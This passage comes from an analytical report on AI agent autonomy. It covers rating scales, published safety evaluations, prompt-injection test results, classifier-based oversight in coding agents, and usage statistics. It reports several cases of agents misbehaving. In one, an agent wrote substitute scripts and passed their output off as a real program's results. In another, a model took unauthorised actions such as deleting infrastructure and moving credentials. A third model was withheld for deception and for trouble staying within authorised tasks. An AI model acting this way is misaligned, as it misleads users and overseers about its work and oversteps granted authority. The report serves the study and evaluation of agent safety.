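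In a team like this, most agents may never deal with a person. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and gives part of the work. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, its user is the agent that made the request. A subagent that regularly asks its coordinator for advice is therefore L3, even if no human reads the exchange. A team of L2 and L3 agents that constantly consult each other could still be an L5 system for the scientist who started it.

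The autonomy level of each agent therefore doesn't show how much human oversight the team has. That oversight depends on how often the agents refer questions to a person outside the team and whether a person can change the work while it is under way.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews a subagent's assignment before the subagent starts, applies the usual rules to its actions, and examines its work and final report at the end. Anthropic says that if the classifier finds a problem in the report, the software still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. The report goes to the parent agent, so a person may learn of the warning only if that agent passes it on. Auto mode also reviews messages between agents, which could otherwise carry a harmful instruction through the team.

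One person cannot follow 950 agents in any detail. Dividing all 21 hours equally among them would allow about 80 seconds per agent. If each agent took 100 actions, in the proportions given in OpenAI's illustration, the team would make 6,840 requests to leave the sandbox. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 19 hours to answer them. With automatic review, the person would have about 29 left to answer.

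A person can answer 29 questions thoughtfully, but depends on the reviewing model to select the right ones. Something similar already happens on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the software engineer Martin Emde has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, including unattended jobs that compile daily notes. Emde's team found that auto mode had blocked something in roughly 10% of the team's sessions since mid-May. Someone who read only those sessions would skip about nine tenths of the work, but would miss any mistakes in sessions where the classifier had blocked nothing.

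### Ratings in December 2026

There is little public documentation of agents that only a company's own staff use, although these may include some of the most autonomous. OpenAI has published part of its internal configuration for Codex, which turns on Auto-review and requires the agent to stay inside the sandbox, ruling out the full-access mode that OpenAI offers its customers.

The four products with a current rating all start at L4. They differ mainly in what triggers them and in what their users can still do.

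| Product, December 2026 | Default level | Highest permitted level | What triggers action | Remaining user control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | L4 (auto mode) | L5 in unattended runs, otherwise L4 | A user's request or a script | Interrupt, edit the plan, set rules; no prompts in most unattended runs |
| Codex | L4 (asks to leave the workspace) | L5 in unattended runs with approvals off, otherwise L4 | A user's request or a script | Interrupt, set the sandbox and the approval policy |
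| Devin | Not rated (L4 in June 2025) | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Dots | L4 | L4 | A user's goal, or something the dot notices | Approve purchases and sign-ins, redirect, pause, remove tasks |
| Muse | Not rated | Not rated | Events such as new listings or emails | Not rated |
| OpenClaw, as Shapira and colleagues configured it | L4 | L4 | A message or a 30-minute timer | Send corrections, restrict its access |

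## Safety evaluations published for the most autonomous products

At the end of 2025, few developers published tests of how their agents behave, although an agent that works alone for an hour can do serious damage if it misreads an instruction or follows instructions from a malicious web page. According to the AI Agent Index website, four of the 13 products it lists at frontier autonomy have agent-specific safety evaluations. Among all 30 products in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23.

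### Counting what is missing

The Index has eight safety fields for each product: guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, internal test results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. The raters found nothing to enter in 135 of the resulting 240 fields.

| Category | Empty safety fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (13 products) | 69 of 104 | 66% |
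| Browser (5) | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat (12) | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All 30 | 135 of 240 | 56% |

In the University of Cambridge's February press release, browser agents were ahead of enterprise products by 64% to 63%. The browser category has so few fields that two or three entries can reverse the order. The chat products' lead is more robust, but it probably has little to do with chat, since the category includes most of the products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish the most about safety. It also includes Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer, which tie for last with one completed field each.

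A field can be empty for a harmless reason, as with ChatGPT Agent, for which the raters found no incidents to record. Claude Code is the only product with all eight fields filled, partly because it had an incident to list, an espionage campaign. Another of the eight fields is for benchmark scores, which measure capability. The total of 135 therefore shows how little developers disclose, but it can't be used to rank products by how dangerous they are.

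The figures for outside testing don't quite agree either. If 23 products have no information about it, the other seven should have some, but Staufer and colleagues name only three with documented tests (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). That count is too low, because the Index entries for ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code also list outside testing.

### The four evaluations

The count of four depends on what qualifies as an evaluation of an agent. In their findings, Staufer and colleagues say that ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have agent-specific system cards, which are developers' reports on tests and safeguards. But in their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they say that only it and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have dedicated cards.

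The lower number makes sense if the card has to be a separate document. For Claude Code, the AI Agent Index cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. For Codex, its *Codex* entry cites an addendum to a system card, with tests of cyberattack skills by an outside security company, Irregular. But these addenda cover some of the product too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published two weeks before the Index's cutoff, describes the Codex sandbox as well as the model's safety training.

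Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a model for building browser agents and is not one of the Index's products. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) reports completion rates on browsing tasks, including 69.0% on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, but no safety scores. For safety, Google relies on its evaluations of the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The closest product in the Index is the Gemini app, which the AI Agent Index's *Gemini* entry rates only L1 to L2.

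ChatGPT Agent is therefore the only one of the four with its own card and an autonomy rating that reaches L4, so on a strict reading the Index's "four of 13" would be one of 13.

### Why testing the model is not enough

A model's resistance to prompt injection can depend on how the injected text reaches it. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives the Sol model a perfect score of 1.000 for resisting injections that arrive through connectors, which are ready-made links to other services. The score falls to 0.910 for function calls, the usual way for developers to add their own tools.

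Testing a model in isolation doesn't cover the effects of an agent's permissions or memory. In the Trajectory Labs tests of Codex, switching from full access to Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks by about two thirds with the same model. An agent that remembers earlier conversations also has more private information to leak.

Staufer and colleagues argue that the people who could run a better test often control only part of the agent. They compare three products. OpenAI makes the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. HubSpot runs the software that coordinates Breeze, but OpenAI supplies the models and customers configure the agents. HubSpot may also see only part of what those agents do once deployed. Perplexity has direct access to the browser in which Comet works. None of the three companies has much control over the outside tools and websites that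 its agent uses.

Suppose a shop uses Breeze to build an agent that merges duplicate customer records. OpenAI can test whether its model follows instructions, but it doesn't know what the shop's records look like. HubSpot can test the template, but not every rule a customer might add. The shop knows that two different customers are called Maria Silva, but it can't inspect the model. If the agent merges the two women's accounts, each company can blame a part of the system it didn't control.

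Some safeguards for Google's computer-use model cross these boundaries. Google trained the model to ask for confirmation before high-stakes actions when the developer's instructions require it. A monitoring system also requires confirmation for actions such as payments, and Google's terms prohibit developers from bypassing this. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* describes another service that assesses each proposed action before the software runs it. Google and the developer therefore both affect whether the finished product pauses before a payment, and only a test of that product would show whether their safeguards work together.

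### What OpenAI tested in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) came out on 17 July 2025, the day the product launched. Its product-specific tests cover prompt injection, mistakes by the agent and harmful requests from users. The table compares some results with those of the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent. Higher scores are better.

| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Operator (o3) |
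|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages, text browser | 99.5% | Not given |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Resists attempts to extract data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Resists attempts to make it fetch private data and send it out | 67% | 75% |
| Asks the user before an action that needs confirmation | 91.0% | 92.1% |
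| Asks the user before completing a financial transaction | 100.0% | Not given |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 98% |

ChatGPT Agent did worse than its predecessor on four of the five tests that have scores for both. The largest drop was in refusing high-stakes financial tasks. A buyer can't get this kind of information from a list of safeguards.

The model failed to resist a third of the attacks that tried to make it fetch private data. OpenAI tested only the model's own behaviour, so a third would not necessarily have succeeded against the product. The product also had automated monitors, requests for confirmation, limits on the command line's network access and "watch mode" on sensitive sites. OpenAI's card is the clearest agent-specific one, but it gives no success rate for attacks on the model and these safeguards together, although this is the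 type of attack that most concerns browser agents.

The confirmation tests are the most relevant to autonomy, since an L4 agent's safety depends on its judgement about when to ask. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were grading errors. For the most serious actions, the agent asked 100.0% of the time before changing permissions or completing a transaction, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials behind these figures.

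Some of the other tests were very small. In one, OpenAI's staff tried eight tasks in which the agent might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. An agent that failed such tasks 30% of the time would still pass eight in a row about one time in 17, so this result rules out only a very unreliable agent.

### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI tested its protections against biological weapons much more thoroughly, and it tested the product as a whole. It gave 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety a pre-release version that included early forms of its monitors. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. For each, OpenAI then fixed the weakness or decided its policy allowed the content. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, meaning methods that work on many forbidden questions, and OpenAI patched them. The research organisation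 FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the product and found three ways past some of its defences, but none past all.

These tests mostly checked whether the agent would give dangerous information to someone who wanted it. That is a serious risk, but an ordinary customer who leaves an agent alone with their email has different concerns. Several security companies also attacked the agent with prompt injections before launch, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping future attackers.

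The outside tests also revealed behaviour that a question-and-answer test would probably have missed. The biosecurity group SecureBio asked the agent to use a protein-design program. The agent couldn't install it, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. A user who received only the finished report would have had little reason to suspect the substitution. SecureBio had seen the same fault in o3 after similar tool failures.

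SecureBio's work also shows that a product can change partway through testing. The agent apparently stopped searching and running code over many steps. It began answering after a single step, usually of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. Testing it only in that state would have underestimated its capabilities.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with memory disabled so that attackers could not extract data from it, and said it might revisit this decision. By the end of 2025, the AI Agent Index listed access to chat history and stored memories among the agent's features. The July results don't cover the agent with these features.

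### Comet and the other browser agents

The AI Agent Index has no comparable document for Perplexity's Comet, which has a higher autonomy rating. The raters found no internal safety results, third-party tests, sandboxing or benchmark scores in the public sources for Comet's entry. Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, and it ran a bug bounty. But customers could not tell from the public record how often Comet resisted attacks, whether it asked before buying something, or how its safety compared with ChatGPT Agent's.

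Browser Use is rated L5, and its developer disclosed even less. The AI Agent Index found no guardrails or evaluations for it, though the developer does have a process for reporting security flaws. Less autonomous products were not necessarily better documented. The AI Agent Index also found no evaluations or outside tests for Opera Neon, which is only L3.

Whether a company publishes a safety evaluation of its agent seems to depend less on the agent's autonomy than on whether the company develops its own model. All four evaluations counted in the Index come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which already publish system cards for their models and can add a section on agents. Companies that build a scaffold around someone else's model do not routinely publish system cards, and they may assume that the model's developer has done the testing.

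### Unpublished tests and security certificates

Developers may have run safety evaluations without publishing them, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. They use "None found" when they found no public information and reserve "None" for confirmed absence. They also searched only in English and Mandarin.

Developers commented substantively on only four products, but this does not show that the draft entries for the others were correct. Developers had from 12 December 2025 to 11 January to reply, and many of the people who could have answered were presumably on holiday for part of that time. A company might also decline to discuss its tests for legal reasons.

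Enterprise vendors can also argue that their customers ask for different evidence. Many of these vendors hold certifications such as SOC 2, in which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. HubSpot has SOC 2 certification for Breeze, and even Browser Use is certified. HubSpot also commissioned a penetration test, in which the security company PacketLabs tried to break in, but published neither the method nor the results.

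Such audits mostly concern whether unauthorised people can get in. This is useful to check, since a careless vendor could expose every customer's data however well its agents behave. But a vendor could pass its audit without ever testing whether an agent makes mistakes with access that a company gave it, such as sending a confidential price list to the wrong client.

A vendor can't test agents that its customers haven't built yet, but it could test its own templates with their default settings and publish the results as a starting point. At the end of 2025, seven of the 13 enterprise products offered customers ways to set up guardrails but documented no sandboxing. Their customers had to decide which protections an agent needed, with little evidence about how it would behave without them.

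The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding a test's details more than it justifies withholding its results. OpenAI, for example, published the share of injection attacks that its model resisted but did not describe the attacks. Nine of the 30 products also have published capability benchmarks, often without safety results. Staufer and colleagues call this selective disclosure a weaker form of "safety-washing", the use of broad safety statements to imply more evidence than a company has released. The label is harsh on companies that don't know how to test an agent, but it fits those that measure how well their agent performs and publish only the flattering results.

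### The record in December 2026

Some evidence has improved since the Index's cutoff, mostly for coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of the models that now review their agents' actions, and outsiders have attacked both products in realistic settings. These studies measure one control rather than the whole product, but they test it within an agent that has tools and permissions.

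| Product | Published safety evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (withdrawn) | System card, July 2025 | The model's behaviour as an agent; the whole product for biological risks |
| ChatGPT Atlas (discontinued) | OpenAI's account of automated attacks, December 2025 | Prompt injection against the browser agent |
| Claude Code | Studies of auto mode by Anthropic and outsiders, 2026 | The reviewing model, and prompt injection with and without it |
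| Codex | System cards; studies of Auto-review, 2026 | The model, the sandbox, the reviewing model and two permission settings |
| Dots | OpenAI's account of its safeguards, 2026 | Custom rules and a separate check before actions |
| Comet, Devin, Muse and the enterprise platforms | Not established | Not established |

The Index's entries for Comet and the enterprise platforms are a year old, and it never covered Devin or Muse, so the last row does not show that these products lack evaluations.

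Two of the better-documented products are no longer on sale. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published nine days before the Index's cutoff, describes how the company used an automated attacker to find and patch weaknesses in the Atlas browser's agent mode. Dots have since taken over some of the same work, such as shopping and signing in to websites, but results for an older agent can't be assumed to apply to a product that runs continuously and starts tasks itself. Users of dots can learn from a list of safeguards what should stop a mistaken purchase, but they can't learn from it how often those safeguards work.

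OpenAI has continued to publish detailed results for its models, and its system card for GPT-5.6 includes tests of attacks hidden in material such as emails, web pages and files. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in an August update, these attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three models in the series. When the attacker typed the instructions directly, Sol failed about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic notes that these rates are shares of attempted attacks in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance that a company using the model will suffer a breach.

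According to NeuralTrust's account of the same system card, Sol took actions that users had not authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials. OpenAI attributes this to the model's greater persistence. Persistence also lets an agent finish a long job without help, so a developer who adopts the newer model for its autonomy may get more of these actions too. How many reach a customer's systems would depend on the product's sandbox and approvals.

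### GPT-6.1 Astra

An evaluation can also prevent a release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

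Both faults are especially dangerous when an agent works unattended. A person who approves each step might notice an action outside the task, but someone who reads only the agent's final summary depends on that summary being honest. By holding back the model, OpenAI kept these faults out of its own agents and any other companies' products that would have used it. Testing a single product could not have done that, which is a good reason to test models thoroughly as well as the agents built on them.

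The decision also had a drawback for OpenAI, which says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. This supports the claim that developers do important testing out of public view, at least at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about smaller companies, which may have neither the staff to run such tests nor a model of their own to hold back.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). To judge whether the new model had fixed the problem, a customer would need both models' scores on the same tests and the passing score OpenAI required. A customer planning to run the new model in an agent with access to email and payments would also need results for that agent, tested with the permissions they intended to give it.

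## Usage records: how much independence people grant

Usage records show how much of the independence available to an agent people actually let it use. A coding agent's settings may permit hours of unsupervised work, but the agent will rarely work that long for someone who gives it only small jobs. Anthropic published the most detailed records in February 2026, covering months when Claude Code still asked users to approve each action by default. OpenAI, Perplexity and several outside groups have since released other records.

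### Anthropic's two sources

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow a session from start to finish and see how long the agent worked, when it stopped and whether the user had interrupted it. Nearly all of the agent's work was programming.

The second source was Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of agent, but the researchers couldn't reliably tell which requests belonged to the same session, so they examined 998,481 tool calls individually. A call that issues a refund might be an agent's first step or its fiftieth, and a person might check the refund later in software that Anthropic can't see.

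For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data themselves. Claude classified it, judging, for example, whether a person was involved and how risky an action was.

### How long agents work

The median Claude Code turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then fell to about 42. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people who had spent the holidays on hobby projects may have returned to more narrowly defined work.

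Two other groups have measured turns in the same product. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the research newsletter jellyfishresearch, uses records from companies whose staff work with Claude Code.

| Source | Claude Code users | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
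|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users, to early 2026 | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at the January peak |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers, February to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| jellyfishresearch | Company staff, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

The one-minute median is the shortest turn length that jellyfishresearch can record, because its formula adds a minute to every turn. In all three sources, most turns are very short and a few are very long.

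An agent may do little by itself during a long turn. In a small sample of the longest runs, jellyfishresearch found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software checks to finish. Another resumed every ten minutes, checked something and produced nothing. Conversely, a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn, as can an agent that divides the work among subagents.

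Turn length also depends on the product. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two Perplexity products, Search and the more autonomous Computer, using pairs of sessions that began with nearly identical queries. Computer worked for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Because the queries were so similar, most of this 47-fold difference probably comes from how Perplexity built the products, and little of it from how much users trusted them. Three of the paper's four authors work for Perplexity (PPC Land, *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*), which casts more doubt on its claims about quality and cost than on its measurement of running time.

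OpenAI's records also show how many agents a person runs at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up the time each user's Codex agents were active in a day, excluding gaps of more than 30 minutes. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. In one week, 28.6% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never had more than one working at a time.

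OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the product unusually well, so their habits are a poor guide to how ordinary offices use it. But those habits show that the length of a turn can understate an agent's independence, because someone running five agents at once can't follow them all closely, even if each stops after ten minutes.

Codex users are also assigning bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues took a small sample of individual accounts and had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These figures count requests, and some of those jobs will have failed.

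### How people supervise them

In Anthropic's records, experienced Claude Code users turned on full auto-approve in over 40% of sessions, about twice as often as beginners. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise agents. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction. A log can't show whether the user was watching and satisfied or away during the other 91% of turns.

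Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 7% of cases, they had received enough help to continue alone.

The agent's own reasons for stopping roughly indicate its level on the scale of Feng and colleagues. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%, which is how an L3 agent consults its user. It stopped because of missing credentials in 12% and to request approval in 11%, which are the blockers that stop an L4 agent. By this rough count, the L3 reasons were about twice as common as the L4 reasons. The figures predate auto mode, which discourages clarifying questions.

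The sources disagree about whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often. In their Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Their developers were a self-selected group, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. Still, outside evidence that the agent rarely asks is worrying, because an L4 agent's user depends on it to ask at the right moment.

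Baumann and colleagues observed that users mostly corrected the agent after it had finished. Users rejected the result, reported a failure or asked for changes after roughly 46% of prompts. This usually works well enough in programming, since a developer can discard bad code before anyone uses it, but it would be expensive with an agent that buys plane tickets.

Even in programming, later checks miss problems. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user saved to the project. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in those sessions, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The kinds of project may differ, so the agent's independence may not explain the whole gap. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

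Among company staff, jellyfishresearch classed 83% of the longest turns as lightly supervised, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. It measured supervision as the share of a turn's time in which a person was involved, so the difference partly reflects the length of the turns. Two minutes of typing takes up about 67% of a three-minute turn but only about 2% of a 90-minute one.

### Who makes the decisions

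Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) avoids some of the problems with turn length by counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

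On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, a shop owner who asks for a stock-tracking program might decide that it should warn them when fewer than ten items are left, and let Claude choose the programming language.

An L4 agent makes the plan itself, so this division looks more like L2 or L3. The comparison is imperfect because the planning decisions include choosing the task, which the user does even with an L5 agent. A user could therefore make a large share of the planning decisions in one detailed instruction and then leave. But the typical session had about four turns, so most users came back.

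Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and occasionally more than 100. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew their subject got longer stretches of work from each prompt. Claude took about five actions per prompt in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. "Expert" here means someone who understands the task, such as an accountant who can specify exactly which rules a program must enforce, whether or not they can code. Anthropic found hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novice sessions and in 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or higher. The people best able to judge the results therefore tended to get the longest chains of actions. This is reassuring, but the pattern might not last if developers make long unattended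 runs the default for everyone.

### Scores for risk and autonomy

Anthropic had Claude score tool calls on its public API for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. They set no fixed criteria for each number, so the scores are useful for comparing clusters but don't correspond to the five levels.

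| Cluster of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a backdoor that steals software passwords | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most clusters of calls had low risk scores, while autonomy varied widely. Only a few scored high on both. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls, including the password thefts, came from security tests. It couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

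Averages can also hide dangerous actions. A cluster of trades with an average risk of 2.2 might contain thousands of tiny orders and a few ruinous ones. To protect privacy, Anthropic's system drops clusters with too few customers or calls, so a dangerous use unique to one company would not appear.

Of all the calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. The 73% is an upper bound because the researchers found that Claude's classifications of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes detected involvement where there was none. However, some customers may have people review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

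Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People supervise complex tasks less closely, even though mistakes in them may be harder to find, because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds.

### Beyond programming

Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The concentration was even stronger among the 177,436 publicly available agent tools studied in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), where software-related tools were 67% of the total and 90% of downloads. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected the tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

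Stein also sorted the tools by what they do. Some only read data or help with analysis, while "action" tools change something, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and much of the rise came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. This is growth in agency, the range of actions available, and doesn't directly measure whether agents ask before acting. Stein estimated use from downloads, which include some tools that people never ran.

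Perplexity's Comet, the browser agent that Staufer and colleagues rate L4 to L5, has very different users. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), by researchers from Perplexity and Harvard, drew on hundreds of millions of queries between July and October 2025. Personal matters accounted for 55% of requests to the agent, professional work for 30% and education for 16%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9% of requests, while all shopping tasks combined made up 10%.

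A product can therefore have one of the highest ratings for designed autonomy while people use it largely for homework, documents and browsing. A mistake in a summary of lecture notes does little harm, but 7% of requests to Comet were to manage users' accounts, where a mistake could lock someone out or change the wrong setting.

In more recent research, three outside groups studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that more than half involved delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). This can be consistent with the low risk scores on Anthropic's API. Preparing a company's tax return is consequential, but most of the individual tool calls would be harmless, such as opening a spreadsheet or adding a column.

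### The deployment overhang

Anthropic claims that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models exercise less autonomy than they can handle. It points out that the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that older models could already have worked for longer. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only 42 minutes.

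The comparison with METR is the weakest part of the argument, and Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is how long a person would need for the work, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude Code ran. These times can differ widely, and Yang and colleagues estimate that their matched tasks took 269 minutes with Perplexity's Search and 36 with Computer. If Claude Code finished a five-hour job in 42 minutes, it would be working at the limit METR measured, and there would be no overhang. METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate, and few people would leave an agent alone with important work at that rate.

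The staff figures could reflect an overhang, but people may also have intervened less because the agent got better, in which case the autonomy they granted grew with its capability. The steady growth is also less clear in later data. jellyfishresearch saw the longest turns jump above 150 minutes soon after people adopted Claude Opus 4.7, then settle near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range.

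Short turns are not evidence of mistrust either, because the task itself can be small, as when a developer asks the agent to rename a variable and it finishes in 20 seconds. To show an overhang, researchers would have to find tasks on which users restricted the agent and establish that it would have succeeded without those restrictions. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into the users' saved work, which suggests that the agent would often have failed.

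The better evidence for an overhang is that users approved more than nine in ten of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those pauses changed nothing, so removing many of them would have done little harm. This supports fewer routine interruptions, which auto mode has since provided, but not leaving agents alone for much longer on difficult work, where users make most of the planning decisions and often reject the result.

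### Unattended runs and small percentages

Usage records are least complete for the most autonomous runs. Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues exclude batch jobs from their running times. These exclusions leave out the scripted runs that can reach L5. Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity and makes measuring it a priority. Its API data probably include some of these runs, but only as separate tool calls.

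Outsiders also know little about how developers use agents in their own research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one of the few figures. Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development estimates the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. People still supervised the work. "Leading" could mean choosing the experiments or only organising steps a researcher had already chosen, so the figure can't be converted into a level of autonomy. But if the trend is even roughly right, usage studies from early 2026 already describe the most advanced users poorly.

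Small percentages can also represent many actions. Only 0.8% of the tool calls on Anthropic's API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions in the sample alone, and a service that handled 100 million calls a day would take 800,000 at the same rate. At the peak, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, at least as long as 60 median turns.

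The 0.8% probably understates the share of agents that take irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so agents that make many calls count more heavily. Suppose a coding agent makes 199 file edits that can be undone, while a customer-service agent sends one email promising a refund, which its company can't take back. Only 0.5% of their calls are irreversible, but half of the agents have taken an irreversible action.

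## Controlled tests of working alone and of staying within authority

Usage records depend on the jobs people give their agents. In a controlled test, researchers choose the jobs and settings, so they can see how an agent handles a harder task or a vaguer instruction. Most of these tests measure how much an agent can finish without help. A newer group, nearly all from 2026, measures whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, meaning the actions its user has permitted for the task.

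### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what an agent can finish alone is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR estimates the horizon in four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, from small operations on a computer to research engineering, and METR times them.
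2. The agent attempts the same tasks without help, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, to relate the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale every doubling is an equal step, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

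In symbols, the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. If b were 0.5, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, the curve would look like this:

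| Time a person needs | t/h | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 1/16 | 80% |
| 3 hours | 1/4 | 67% |
| 12 hours | 1 | 50% |
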